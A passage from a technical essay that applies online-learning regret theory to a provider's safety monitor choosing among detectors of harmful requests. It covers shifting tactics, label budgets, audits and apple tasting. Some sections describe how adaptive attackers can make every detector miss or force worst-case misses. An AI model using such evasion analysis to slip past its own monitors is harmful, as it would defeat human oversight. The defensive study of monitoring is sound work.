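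As the path length approaches $T$, the bound exceeds $T$ and becomes useless. A better algorithm would not help, because regret of order $T$ is unavoidable against a comparator with unlimited switches, as Daniely and colleagues note. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two detectors makes an error in each round. Past tosses carry no information about the next one, so the monitor loses half a point per round on average, whatever probabilities it uses. The comparator is chosen with the tosses already known, so it picks the right detector every time and loses nothing. The monitor's expected regret is therefore $T/2$.

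The counting argument for Fixed Share fails in the same way when switches are unlimited, because $N$ detectors and $T$ requests then allow $N^T$ sequences. *Fixed Share Forecaster*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Michigan, shows that if Hedge treats all these sequences as equal experts, the regret bound becomes a multiple of $T\sqrt{\ln N}$. With 16 detectors and the constant from the Hedge bound, that is $1.18\,T$, more than the monitor could lose by getting every request wrong. The algorithm also stops learning. Each sequence that has done well so far has equally many continuations with each detector, so the monitor chooses among the detectors with equal probability on every request.

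Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that average regret per round can still shrink to zero when the number of switches keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than $T/(\log T\,\log\log T)$, where $T$ is the total number of requests. This result is less useful to a monitor than it may seem, because $T$ includes harmless requests, which are the majority. If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks and every attack uses a different tactic from the one before, there are only 999 switches, about one for every thousand requests, but the monitor sees each tactic only once before the next one replaces it.

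## When does low regret mean few missed attacks?

A monitor's total loss is the comparator's loss plus the regret. The monitor misses few attacks only if both are small, and a regret bound limits only the regret. In the running example, with a million requests, 1,000 attacks, five changes of tactics and 16 detectors, most of the bounds given so far are too large to be useful. Sharper versions of the same proofs give much smaller bounds.

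For the numbers below, we assume that a miss has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.01, and the provider learns immediately whether each request was an attack.

### The bounds in the running example

A monitor that lets every request through has a loss of 1,000, so a bound is only useful if it is below 1,000. Hedge's bound, $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, is about 1,177, and Fixed Share's bound, tuned to five switches, is about 6,430. Both are vacuous, because a monitor that catches nothing would satisfy them.

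If one request in a thousand is still an attack, Hedge's regret bound falls below the number of attacks after about 1.4 million requests, or 139 days. If attackers keep changing tactics at the same rate, Fixed Share's bound stays above the number of attacks however long the run. The number of switches then grows with the number of requests, so the bound remains at about 6.3 losses per thousand requests, compared with one attack per thousand.

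The strongly adaptive bounds look even worse. Daniely and colleagues allow each copy inside SAOL a regret of $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With that constant, and with the logarithm in their bound taken to base 2, the bound at the millionth request is about $829\sqrt\tau$ on a stretch of $\tau$ requests. This exceeds $\tau$, and so rules out nothing, on stretches shorter than about 688,000 requests, which is more than two thirds of the whole period.

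For the coin-betting method of Jun and colleagues, with the same copies, the factor is about 113 instead of 829, and the shortest stretch with any protection is about 12,700 requests, a little over a day of traffic. (Hedge's own smaller constant would bring the two lengths down to about 654,000 and 8,500.)

This is a large improvement, but the bound for a stretch of 12,700 requests is 12,700, and such a stretch contains only about 13 attacks. Over the full million requests, the bound is about 113,000. The factor also rises slowly as the monitor runs, so even a stretch that starts with the first request has to reach nearly 19 billion requests before the bound falls below the number of attacks. At 10,000 requests a day, that would take about 5,100 years.

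### Weak bounds and weak algorithms

An algorithm can perform well even when its regret bound is vacuous. In Jun and colleagues' artificial test, the best expert changed every 300 rounds. For each 300-round phase, the coin-betting bound is at least 900, three times the largest possible loss, and SAOL's bound is several thousand. Yet the algorithms found the new best expert well before each phase ended.

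The same is true of Fixed Share in the running example. With a learning rate of 0.5 and $a=0.00001$, a trailing detector catches up after 12 to 29 attacks, as calculated earlier. Five changes of tactics should therefore cause very roughly 60 to 150 misses, far fewer than 6,430.

Most of the gap comes from the step in the proof that uses Hoeffding's inequality to add $\eta/8$ to the bound for every request. That amount is right if one detector has a loss of 0 and another a loss of 1. More generally, if the highest and lowest losses on request $t$ differ by $r_t$, the inequality adds only $\eta r_t^2/8$. On a harmless request that every detector handles correctly, $r_t = 0$ and the request adds nothing.

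The bound for Fixed Share then becomes

$$R_T^{(m)}\;\le\;\frac{K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta V}{8},\qquad V=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^2$$

where $K=\ln N+m\ln\frac Na+(T-m-1)\ln\frac1{1-a}$ is the price of not knowing which detectors to use or when to switch. In the example, the 1,000 attacks contribute at most 1,000 to $V$. If each of the 16 detectors wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and they rarely flag the same ones, about 8,000 harmless requests have a gap of 0.01. Squared, these gaps add less than 1. So $V$ is about 1,001, where the standard bound has $T$, a million.

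With the best settings for this $V$, the regret is at most about 203. With the faster settings just mentioned, it is at most 168 plus one sixteenth of the number of attacks, or 231 in total. The standard bound gave no useful guarantee for those faster settings. The new bound depends on the detectors rarely disagreeing about harmless requests, which a provider can check on its own traffic.

This refinement is consistent with the proof that adversaries can force Hedge to its full worst-case regret. The adversaries in that proof make the detectors disagree round after round, which cannot happen if nearly all requests are harmless and nearly all detectors recognise them as harmless.

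Some algorithms benefit when detectors agree, without special tuning. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) analyses AdaHedge, a form of Hedge that adjusts its own learning rate. One of AdaHedge's regret bounds depends on the variance of the detectors' losses, weighted by the monitor's trust in each detector and summed over all requests. A request adds nothing to this sum if all detectors do equally well on it.

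### Small-loss bounds

A different change to the proof makes the bound depend on $L$, the total loss of the best detector. For any loss $x$ between 0 and 1, $e^{-\eta x}\le 1-(1-e^{-\eta})\,x$. This means that the logarithm of Hedge's total weight falls by at least $1-e^{-\eta}$ times the monitor's expected loss. As in the original proof, it can fall by at most $\eta L+\ln N$ altogether. The monitor's expected loss is therefore at most

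$$\frac{\eta L+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

With a suitable learning rate, this gives

$$R_T\;\le\;\sqrt{2L\ln N}+\ln N$$

Theorists call this a small-loss bound. *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2020) traces the idea to a 1994 paper by Littlestone and Warmuth and to Freund and Schapire's paper introducing Hedge.

If $L$ is 50, the regret bound is about 19. A detector would have a loss of 50 if, for example, it missed 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 500 harmless requests. The monitor's total loss would then be at most 69, so it would catch at least 931 of the 1,000 attacks. The bound no longer depends on the number of requests, so a year of quiet traffic would not change it.

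But this requires one detector that works against all six tactics. If each detector catches only one tactic, the best single detector misses about 833 attacks. The regret bound is then about 71, which is still small, but the monitor may miss about 904 attacks.

Fixed Share has a small-loss bound for comparators that switch. The proof is the same except that $K$ replaces $\ln N$ and $L$ is now the loss of the best sequence of detectors with at most $m$ switches. In the example, $K$ is about 83, so the regret is at most about 174 when $L=50$.

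To get this bound, the provider must choose the settings using the number of requests, the number of switches and $L$, as Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, point out. Their own algorithm, AdaNormalHedge, needs none of these. For each detector $i$ it keeps two numbers: $R_i$, the monitor's regret to that detector so far, and $C_i$, the sum of the absolute differences between the monitor's loss and the detector's. The weight of the detector is proportional to

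$$\Phi(R_i+1,\,C_i+1)-\Phi(R_i-1,\,C_i+1),\qquad \Phi(R,C)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\max(R,0)^2}{3C}\Big)$$

A detector gets no weight if it has done clearly worse than the monitor and gains weight quickly if it has done better, especially when its losses have rarely differed from the monitor's.

To cover every stretch, Luo and Schapire add a new copy of each detector at every request and count that copy only from then on. The regret on any stretch is at most $\sqrt{2LA}+A$, where $L$ is the best detector's loss on that stretch and $A$ grows with the logarithm of the starting time. For a stretch that begins at the 500,000th request of the running example, $A$ is about 100. Even if one detector catches every attack of a new tactic, the bound still allows about 100 misses, or ten days of attacks. If the best detectors' losses on six equal stretches total 50, the regret bounds for those stretches add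 up to about 750.

| Guarantee against five switches, with $L=50$ | What the provider must know in advance | Regret at most | Total loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share, standard bound | Requests and switches | 6,430 | 6,480 |
| Fixed Share, counting only disagreements | Requests, switches and $V$ | 203 | 253 |
| Fixed Share, small-loss bound | Requests, switches and $L$ | 174 | 224 |
| AdaNormalHedge on every stretch | Nothing | 750 | 800 |

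The last guarantee is only slightly better than the 1,000 losses of a monitor that does nothing. The algorithm also needs a lot of computing resources, since it keeps 16 million copies at the millionth request. Luo and Schapire note that discarding most of the copies, as Hazan and Seshadhri's faster version does, would use fewer resources but make the regret bound somewhat larger.

In *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*, Zhang, Liu and Zhou (2019) prove a small-loss bound that holds for every stretch and needs far fewer copies. For a stretch of length $\tau$ that ends at request $s$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{L\,\log s\,\log\tau}$. The loss must be convex and smooth (its slope changes gradually). It must also lie between 0 and 1 for every permitted choice and be non-negative for choices outside the permitted set.

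A monitor that picks a detector at random fails the last condition because its expected loss is a weighted sum of the detectors' losses, which can fall below zero if some weights are negative. The theorem could apply to a monitor that averages the scores of several classifiers and whose loss is the squared error of that average, which is never negative. But the provider would then have to convert the bound on squared errors into a bound on misses.

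The constants are also large. The proof may cut a stretch as long as one of the six in the example, ending at the millionth request, into as many as 18 blocks, and it adds about 130 to the bound for each. The bound for that stretch is therefore at least 2,350, even if the comparator makes no errors.

A second version from Zhang and colleagues is better suited to rare attacks. It starts a new copy only when the most recent copy's loss passes a set threshold, so it creates none during long quiet periods. The logarithms in the bound depend on accumulated loss instead of time, apart from a very slowly growing term that the researchers treat as constant.

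### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Whether a detector is worth using depends heavily on the choice of losses, here 1 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm. If both errors had a loss of 1, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests would incur a loss of about 500 from false alarms alone. It would have to catch more than half of all attacks to match a monitor that lets everything through. With a loss of 0.01 per false alarm, the same false alarms add up to about 5, and the detector is worth using if it catches at least six attacks.

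The ratio also determines how likely a request must be to be an attack before it is worth blocking. At 100 to 1, blocking has the lower expected loss when the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%.

When misses and false alarms are weighted differently, the regret bound is harder to interpret because it limits only their weighted total. A regret of 174 could mean 174 extra misses or 17,400 extra false alarms. That many false alarms would be 1.7% of traffic, more than four times the refusal rate that held back the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. So a provider with a fixed limit on refusals cannot rely on the bound to stay within it.

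Choosing detectors that rarely flag harmless requests can enforce the budget. If each of the 16 wrongly flags at most 0.05% of harmless requests, a monitor that always follows one of them will wrongly flag at most about 8,000 requests in total. It will wrongly flag about 500 if the detectors' errors on harmless requests don't depend on which detector the monitor is following.

Raising the ratio further soon stops making sense. At 10,000 to 1, blocking all million requests would give a total loss of about 100, a tenth of the loss from letting everything through. If the list contained a detector that blocked everything, it could easily be the best one in hindsight. A higher ratio also doesn't change the number of misses that a given bound allows. The theory requires losses between 0 and 1, so raising the ratio lowers the loss for a false alarm but leaves the loss for a miss at 1.

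### One miss that cannot be undone

Some misses are far worse than others. A provider may accept that a hundred people obtain instructions for a minor fraud, but not that one person obtains working instructions for a biological weapon. A bound on total loss handles this difference badly. If the worst kind of miss is a thousand times as harmful as an ordinary one, it gets a loss of 1 and the ordinary miss gets 0.001. A regret bound of 19 then still allows 19 misses of the worst kind.

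No algorithm can get the worst-case bound below 1. Suppose that one of the 16 detectors catches every attack, but the monitor doesn't know which. An adversary can send an attack that a randomly chosen half of the detectors miss, then another that a random half of the remaining eight miss, and so on, until only one detector has a perfect record after four attacks. Each detector that has already failed misses every later attack with probability one half. The monitor can't tell which detectors will fail next, so it misses each attack with probability one half. On average it misses two of the four attacks, while the best detector misses none.

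A monitor with two expected misses over a period will probably miss at least one attack. Under full labels, the weights depend on the attacks and not on the monitor's random draws, so the draws are independent if the attacker is oblivious. The chance of no misses is then at most $e^{-\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the expected number of misses. This bound is about 14% for $\mu=2$ and less than 1% for $\mu=5$.

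The misses also come mostly just after an attacker changes tactics, because these algorithms learn from errors. The average loss per request can be very low over a long period even if the first successful attack caused serious harm.

For a narrow category of very dangerous requests, a provider can block whatever any detector flags instead of choosing between detectors. If 1% of traffic falls into that category and the detectors' false alarm rates are the same there as elsewhere, this causes about 80 false alarms per million requests. The rates are probably higher there, since harmless questions about dangerous subjects look more like attacks. This policy also only stops attacks that at least one detector recognises.

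### When every detector misses

Suppose the sixth tactic in the running example gets past all 16 detectors. The monitor misses all 167 attacks in that stretch, but so would any detector the provider could have used instead, so the regret on the stretch is zero, ignoring false alarms. Static, shifting, adaptive and dynamic regret can all be low even when the monitor misses every attack, because each compares the monitor only with detectors on the list.

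Some of the bounds even improve when every detector misses an attack, because the detectors all have the same loss and the attack adds nothing to $V$. A provider that looked only at regret could conclude that its monitor was working perfectly during weeks when every attack succeeded.

Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997), in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, seek an algorithm that does well whenever some mixture of the experts does well. They note that an adversary can make it suffer large losses only by inflicting large losses on every mixture. This guarantee is reassuring in forecasting, where outcomes aren't chosen to defeat all the forecasters at once. It is less reassuring for a safety monitor, because an attacker is looking for an attack that defeats every mixture.

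With full labels, the provider can at least see this happening, because it can calculate every detector's loss on any past stretch of traffic. If the best detector's loss is high, the monitor needs a new detector, because reweighting the existing ones will not help. If the best detector's loss is low but the monitor's loss is high, the problem is the algorithm that chooses between detectors.

A longer and more varied list of detectors lowers the risk that all of them will miss the same attacks. Lengthening the list raises the bounds slowly, because they grow only with the logarithm of the number of detectors. If $L$ is 50, going from 16 detectors to 256 raises Hedge's small-loss bound from 19 to 29. However, sixteen thresholds on one classifier add much less protection than sixteen different classifiers, because an attack that the classifier scores near zero gets past all of the thresholds.

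### Detectors that specialise

Many useful detectors are relevant to only a few requests. One might look for dangerous chemistry and have nothing to say about computer code. Freund and colleagues call such experts specialists, and say that a specialist is awake when it makes a prediction and asleep when it abstains. Their method changes the usual algorithm very little:

1. When a request arrives, find out which specialists are awake.
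2. Make the decision using only those, with their weights scaled to add up to 1.
3. Update the weights of the awake specialists in the usual way, but keep their combined weight unchanged. Leave the sleeping ones as they were.

Since no specialist may be awake all the time, the comparison with each one covers only the requests on which it was awake. For predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, with equal costs for both kinds of error, they give a version whose expected number of mistakes on those requests is at most

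$$\frac{\eta L+\ln N}{2\ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}}$$

if a specialist made $L$ mistakes on them and all $N$ specialists started with equal weights. For 16 specialists and $L=50$, a learning rate of 0.4 gives at most 63 mistakes. With 100,000 specialists and a rate of 0.8, the limit is still only 80. Freund and colleagues had numbers of that size in mind: their example is sorting news articles into categories, with a specialist for each word or combination of words that wakes up when it appears in the article.

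Specialists also provide a stronger comparator. A provider that sorts requests into ten subjects can assign one of 16 detectors to each subject in $16^{10}$, or about a trillion, ways. Ten specialists for each detector, one per subject, represent all of these assignments with 160 weights. Running Hedge separately within each subject keeps the regret to the best assignment below about 80 if that assignment has a loss of 50. This bound is higher than 19, but the best assignment may have a much lower loss than any single detector used for every subject.

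### Detectors that arrive later

We can treat a detector that does not exist yet as a specialist that is still asleep. Mourtada and Maillard (2017) study this case in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*. New experts may appear at any round, and their total number is not known in advance. Regret to a new expert counts only from the round it arrives.

The basic algorithm, GrowingHedge, gives a new detector the weight it would have had if its past losses had equalled the monitor's. This keeps it from starting far behind detectors with a good record or far ahead of those with a bad one. If a provider adds one detector to the original 16 and gives all 17 the same starting weight, the monitor's regret to the new detector from its arrival onwards is at most $(\ln 17)/\eta$.

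The proof requires the loss to be exp-concave, which is a form of curvature. Squared error meets this condition, but a simple count of misses does not. For squared error on scores between 0 and 1, $\eta$ can be one half and the bound is about 5.7. Mourtada and Maillard suggest their results should extend to other bounded losses if the learning rate changes over time, but they do not prove it.

Luo and Schapire's analysis covers misses directly because AdaNormalHedge does not need to know how many experts there will be. When a seventeenth detector is added in the running example, both of its running totals start at zero. If the detector then catches every attack without false alarms, the monitor's loss after that is at most about 21. If the detector instead has a loss of 8, the monitor's regret is at most about 39.

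Attackers may also return to an old tactic once the provider has turned its attention elsewhere. Another of Mourtada and Maillard's algorithms allows the comparator to switch back to earlier detectors, and a third gives a better bound when the comparator keeps returning to a small group of good ones. Identifying a detector then adds to the regret bound once for each member of the group, instead of at every switch. This improvement matters more as the list of detectors grows, because most old detectors will be irrelevant at any given time.

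None of these bounds includes the time it takes to build the new detector. Suppose all 16 detectors miss a new tactic, and the provider needs a week to collect examples, train a classifier and test it for false alarms. At ten attacks a day, the monitor misses 70 that week. Regret to the old detectors is zero because they miss the same attacks, and regret to the new detector starts only once it is built.

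Regret measured against a comparator that had the new detector from the beginning would include those 70 misses, but no algorithm could avoid them by choosing better among the detectors it had. After that week, about 97 attacks of that tactic remain, and AdaNormalHedge would miss at most about 21 of them if the new detector is perfect. Building the detector in half the time would prevent 35 misses, more than even ideal weights could prevent after it arrives. If all five changes of tactics require a new detector and each takes a week to build, 350 of the 1,000 attacks succeed before there are detectors that could stop them.

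## What if the monitor learns the truth about only some requests, and late?

The guarantees described so far assume that the provider learns right after each request whether it was an attack. In practice, somebody has to read the conversation or run a slow and expensive classifier on it, and few providers could do that for all their traffic. Most have to choose which requests to check, and the answers may come days later.

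### What a label reveals

A label is a finding about whether a request was an attack. Theorists distinguish four situations by what the learner finds out after each round.

| Feedback | What the learner finds out | In a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The loss of every detector | Somebody checks every request |
| Bandit | The loss of the detector it followed, and of no other | The provider sees how its decision turned out but cannot tell how the other detectors would have done |
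| One-sided | The truth, but only about requests it flagged | Reviewers check everything the monitor flags and nothing that it allows |
| Purchased | The truth about any request it pays to have checked | Auditors check a limited number of requests |

Under bandit feedback, a learner sees the result only of the option it chose, as a gambler sees the payout only of the slot machine just played. This describes a monitor's situation poorly, because the provider can run all 16 detectors on a stored request. Once an audit establishes that the request was an attack, the provider knows which of the 16 were right. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) studies this situation, in which one label is enough to score every expert.

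Most monitors probably get a mixture of one-sided and purchased labels. Reviewers routinely look at flagged requests, and some users complain when the monitor blocks them. Attacks that the monitor allowed usually stay hidden unless someone looks for them. The bandit case is still worth understanding because it shows what goes wrong when a learner rarely looks at the alternatives.

### Why bandit feedback rules out strong adaptivity

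Daniely and colleagues' proof that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive with bandit feedback uses only two detectors. Suppose detector A has a loss of 0.5 on every request and detector B has a loss of 1. Each time the learner follows B, its regret rises by 0.5. If its regret over a million requests is at most 1,000, it follows B at most 2,000 times on average. If the million requests are divided into 4,000 stretches of 250, there must be at least one stretch where the learner follows B at most 0.5 times on average. The chance that it never follows B in that stretch is therefore at least 50%.

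If B's loss on that stretch is changed to 0 and everything else stays the same, a learner that doesn't follow B during the stretch gets the same feedback as before, so it behaves the same way. It loses 0.5 on each of the 250 requests while B loses nothing, so its regret is 125. The learner doesn't follow B during the stretch with probability at least one half, and otherwise its regret is at least 0 because B has no losses there. The expected regret on the stretch is therefore at least 62.5.

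The same argument works for any numbers. A learner whose regret over $T$ requests is at most $k$ must have regret of at least $\tau/4$ on some stretch of length $\tau = T/4k$. If the learner is strongly adaptive, $k$ is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, so $\tau$ is also of order $\sqrt T$ and grows with $T$. But strong adaptivity requires regret of at most about $\sqrt\tau$ on that stretch, which is much less than $\tau/4$ when $T$ is large. Even much weaker guarantees are impossible, since for any $\varepsilon>0$, no bandit algorithm can keep its regret on every stretch below order $\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$, even with extra factors of $\log T$.

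The learner can still have a guarantee for the whole period. Daniely and colleagues note that a bandit version of Fixed Share has a shifting regret of order $\sqrt{Tm(\ln N+\ln T)N}$, which is $\sqrt N$ times larger than with full feedback, or four times larger for 16 detectors. But the learner can't have protection on every short stretch. It can find out whether B has improved only by following B, and if B is still bad, it loses half a point each time it checks. A learner that checked often enough to notice every short change would have a large regret in periods when nothing changed.

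### One extra observation

This argument fails if the learner can look at one detector while following another. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible*, show that one such extra look per round is enough. Their algorithm, StABL, keeps SAOL's arrangement of copies with different lifetimes, but each copy runs EXP3, the standard bandit version of Hedge. On each request it does the following:

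1. Draw a detector to follow, using the copies' recommendations and the current weight of each copy.
2. Separately, draw a second detector to observe. The learner sees its loss but does not suffer it.
3. Estimate the loss of every detector. For the observed one, divide its loss by the probability of observing it. For all the others, use zero.
4. Update every copy, and the weights of the copies, with these estimates.

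The division in step 3 makes the estimates correct on average. If the learner observes a detector one time in eight, each observation counts eight times. The learner does not use the loss of the detector it followed in these updates, because as the weights become lopsided, it may follow some detectors only once in a million requests. A single observation would then count a million times and outweigh all the others.

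Drawing the second detector uniformly at random would keep the estimates under control, but it would make the regret $\sqrt N$ times larger than necessary. Lu and colleagues instead draw it from an equal mix of two distributions. One is the average of the copies' distributions, and it keeps each copy's regret small. The other gives more weight to any detector that has a high probability under at least one copy, and it keeps the comparison between copies accurate. The regret on every stretch of length $\tau$ is then of order $\sqrt{N\tau\ln N}\,(\ln T)^{1.5}$. For 16 detectors and a million requests, this is about $340\sqrt\tau$, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not state. Earlier strongly adaptive methods such as SAOL needed one observation for each running copy, or 20 observations at the millionth request.

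The most important similarity between a random audit and the second draw is that the provider can choose what to observe without changing what the monitor does. An audit reveals more, because one label gives the losses of all 16 detectors instead of just one. However, Lu and colleagues assume an extra observation on every request, while a provider may audit only one in a hundred.

### What random audits are worth

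Suppose the provider audits each request with probability $q$, decided by a coin toss that has nothing to do with the request or the weights. It updates the algorithm on audited requests and leaves the weights alone in between. If the attacker is oblivious, the regret on audited requests is on average $q$ times the regret on all requests, because the audited ones are a fair sample. A stretch of $\tau$ requests contains about $q\tau$ audits. If the algorithm's regret is at most $c\sqrt n$ on any run of $n$ audited requests, its expected regret on the whole stretch is at most

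$$\frac{c\sqrt{q\tau}}{q}\;=\;c\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{q}}$$

So strongly adaptive guarantees still hold under random audits, but auditing 1% of requests makes the bounds about ten times larger and the shortest stretch with any protection about a hundred times longer. For the coin-betting method, that stretch grows from about 12,700 requests with full labels to about 980,000 with 1% audits, nearly the whole of the running example. The increase is less than a hundredfold because the logarithm in the bound shrinks a little when it counts only audited requests.

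Theorists study static regret with a limited number of labels under the name label-efficient prediction. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, define it as ordinary prediction with experts, except that the learner may see the losses on at most $n$ rounds of its choice. The usual regret bound for random audits is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

In the running example, 10,000 audits give a bound of about 23,500. The sampling argument above gives half that, but both figures far exceed the 1,000 attacks. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) proves matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of labels, and Castro and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same form, a constant times $T\sqrt{\ln(N-1)/n}$. So in the worst case, no method of choosing audits beats choosing them at random by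 more than a constant factor. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz also show that average regret per round can shrink to zero even when the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The Fixed Share bound that counts only requests on which the detectors disagree is tighter here too. It limits regret to about 203 with full labels, about 600 with 10% audits, and about 1,730 with 1% audits, which is still vacuous. At five minutes per audit, auditing 1% of traffic in the running example takes about eight hours of work a day, and auditing 10% takes about 83 hours, or ten people working full time.

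Attackers send ten attacks a day, so auditors who check 1% of requests see one attack every ten days on average. After a change of tactics, about 100 attacks of the new kind arrive before the auditors see one. Each of the six stretches in the example contains only 167 attacks, so there is a 19% chance that the auditors see none of the attacks in a given stretch. Under Fixed Share with a learning rate of 0.5, a trailing detector needs between 12 and 29 audited attacks to catch up. At one every ten days, even 12 would take about 120 days, longer than the whole period. A larger learning rate would shorten this, but then one mistaken label could change which detector the monitor follows.

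Some algorithms do better when losses vary little. Mitra and Gopalan prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{Q^*T\ln N/n}$, where $Q^*$ measures how much the best detector's loss varies around its average. A detector that misses 50 attacks and makes no other errors has a $Q^*$ of about 50, so $n = 10{,}000$ audits would give a bound of about 118, apart from constants. But the theorem applies only if $nQ^*/T$ is at least $1458N^2\ln(NT)$. In the running example, $nQ^*/T$ is 0.5 and the required minimum is about 6 million, so the theorem doesn't apply.

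### Checking before deciding

Auditors may also look at a request before the monitor acts on it, and then the provider can simply do what they recommend. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, study this case, using the example of a platform that moderates posts and can send at most $k$ of them to human reviewers. They choose the reviewed posts at random and learn only from those. The regret is at most

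$$2\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{k}},\;\frac{T^2\ln N}{k^2}\right\}$$

The second term is new, and it becomes much smaller than the first when $k$ is well above $T^{2/3}$ (10,000 for a million requests). With 100,000 reviews, regret is at most about 555, compared with about 7,400 under the usual bound for the same number of audits after the fact.

Correcting 100,000 requests also helps offset errors on the others, because reviewers get every request they check right, whereas the best single detector makes mistakes on some of them. The monitor therefore has negative regret on reviewed requests, which lowers the bound on its total regret. Russo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on how this regret depends on $T$ and $k$. With 10,000 reviews or fewer, checking beforehand does not improve the order of the bound, and it makes users wait. It does stop the attacks that reviewers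 see, but if they choose requests at random, that is only ten of the 1,000 attacks.

### Learning only from flagged requests

If a provider deletes every request it allows, it cannot audit them later, so it can learn about a request only by flagging it. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long named this problem apple tasting in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992). *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a learner examines apples one at a time and finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. Tasting corresponds to flagging a request and sending it to a reviewer. Grant and Leslie point out in *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) that credit card companies face the same problem, since they learn immediately whether a transaction was fraudulent only if they pay to investigate it.

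A monitor that receives labels only for requests it flags can keep following a detector that allows a new tactic. It receives no labels for those attacks, so the detector's weight never falls. The monitor must therefore flag some requests it would otherwise allow.

Helmbold and colleagues found a general way to do this, which Raman and colleagues summarise. It starts with any deterministic learner that, with full labels, makes at most $M_+$ false alarms and $M_-$ misses. The apple-tasting version then makes at most

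$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

errors on average. The second term reflects a trade-off. If the monitor flags a fraction $q$ of the requests it would have allowed, it finds one miss in every $1/q$, so each of the original learner's misses becomes about $1/q$ misses. The random flags themselves cause up to $qT$ false alarms. The sum $M_-/q+qT$ is smallest at $q=\sqrt{M_-/T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{TM_-}$.

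For a learner with ten misses in a million requests, this is about 6,300 errors, half of them misses. If a false alarm counts as only 0.01 of a miss, more flagging is worthwhile, and the best $q$ rises to 3.2%. The monitor then misses at most about 316 attacks, but it also flags about 31,600 harmless requests at random, far more than a provider could accept. A provider that stores requests and audits them later gets the same information without blocking anyone.

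When one of the 16 detectors is perfect, the monitor can limit its errors even with one-sided feedback. It flags a request whenever any detector that has not yet made an error flags it. The perfect detector is always one of these, so the monitor never misses an attack. Every false alarm rules out at least one other detector, so there are at most 15 false alarms. Raman and colleagues consider any set of detection rules, finite or infinite, that contains a perfect rule. They show that the best possible number of errors is constant, as it is here, grows like $\sqrt T$, or grows in proportion to $T$. With full labels, only the constant and proportional cases occur.

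Raman and colleagues prove that if no rule is perfect, or if some labels are wrong, the best achievable regret lies between $\sqrt{dT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{dT\ln T}$. Here $T$ is the number of requests and $d$ is the Littlestone dimension, the number of errors an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner sees every label and one rule is perfect. For 16 detectors, $d$ is at most 4. With $d=4$ and a million requests, the two bounds are about 707 and 22,300, with misses and false alarms counted equally.

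Both limits grow roughly like $\sqrt T$, the same rate as with full feedback. Grant and Leslie place this result in a general theory of learning with partial information, which sorts problems with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes by their best possible regret: constant, $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ and $T$. Apple tasting belongs to the $\sqrt T$ class. The problem is harder when every label adds a fixed amount to the loss, and it then falls in the $T^{2/3}$ class, as Mitra and Gopalan explain. The rate comes from adding the loss from $n$ labels, which is proportional to $n$, to a regret of about $T/\sqrt n$. The total is smallest when $n$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. Apple tasting is easier because flagging is sometimes the right decision, and the label then adds no loss.

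These results rely on random flags. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) shows that, when one rule is perfect, a deterministic algorithm can learn whenever a randomised one can, making on the order of $\sqrt{dT\log T}$ errors. This bound still holds against a reactive attacker, because an attacker who knows a deterministic algorithm can already predict everything it will do and gains nothing more by watching it.

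In all of this work, the opponent decides the order in which requests arrive. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) instead lets the learner choose which item to examine next from a known collection, as a provider could do with a day's stored traffic. When one rule is perfect, the number of errors can grow with the number of items, $n$, at one of four rates. The new rate is faster than constant but no faster than $\log n$.

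A reviewer who chooses the order of requests can make far fewer errors. Suppose some threshold on a classifier's score perfectly separates attacks from harmless requests, but nobody knows where it is. If an opponent controls the order, they can place each request in the range of scores that is still uncertain and force an error almost every time. The reviewer would instead start at the highest score and work down. The first harmless request shows that everything below it is also harmless, so the reviewer makes at most one error. Real scores do not separate attacks perfectly, and without a perfect rule the regret returns to order $\sqrt n$ at best, up to logarithmic factors. Reviewing stored requests also does not stop the attacks among them.

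### Aiming audits at suspicious traffic

Only about ten of the 10,000 random audits in the running example find an attack. The other 9,990 or so seem wasted on harmless requests, most of which no detector flags.

Castro and colleagues make this intuition precise for the case where misses and false alarms have equal losses. Let $x$ be the share of the total weight that belongs to detectors flagging a request. They audit the request with probability

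$$\min\{\,4x(1-x)+\eta/3,\;1\,\}$$

where $\eta$ is Hedge's learning rate. If the detectors are evenly split, this is 1, and if they all agree, it is close to zero. The loss of each audited request is then divided by the probability of auditing it, as in StABL. Castro and colleagues prove that the regret bound is exactly the one Hedge has with every label.

In the running example, with the same false alarm rates as before, this rule needs fewer than 4,500 audits instead of a million, though the bound is still vacuous. Castro and colleagues also show that about $\sqrt T/\Delta^2$ labels are enough if one detector's expected loss is lower than the others' by at least $\Delta$ on every request. With one attack in a thousand requests, $\Delta$ is so small that this number of labels exceeds the number of requests.

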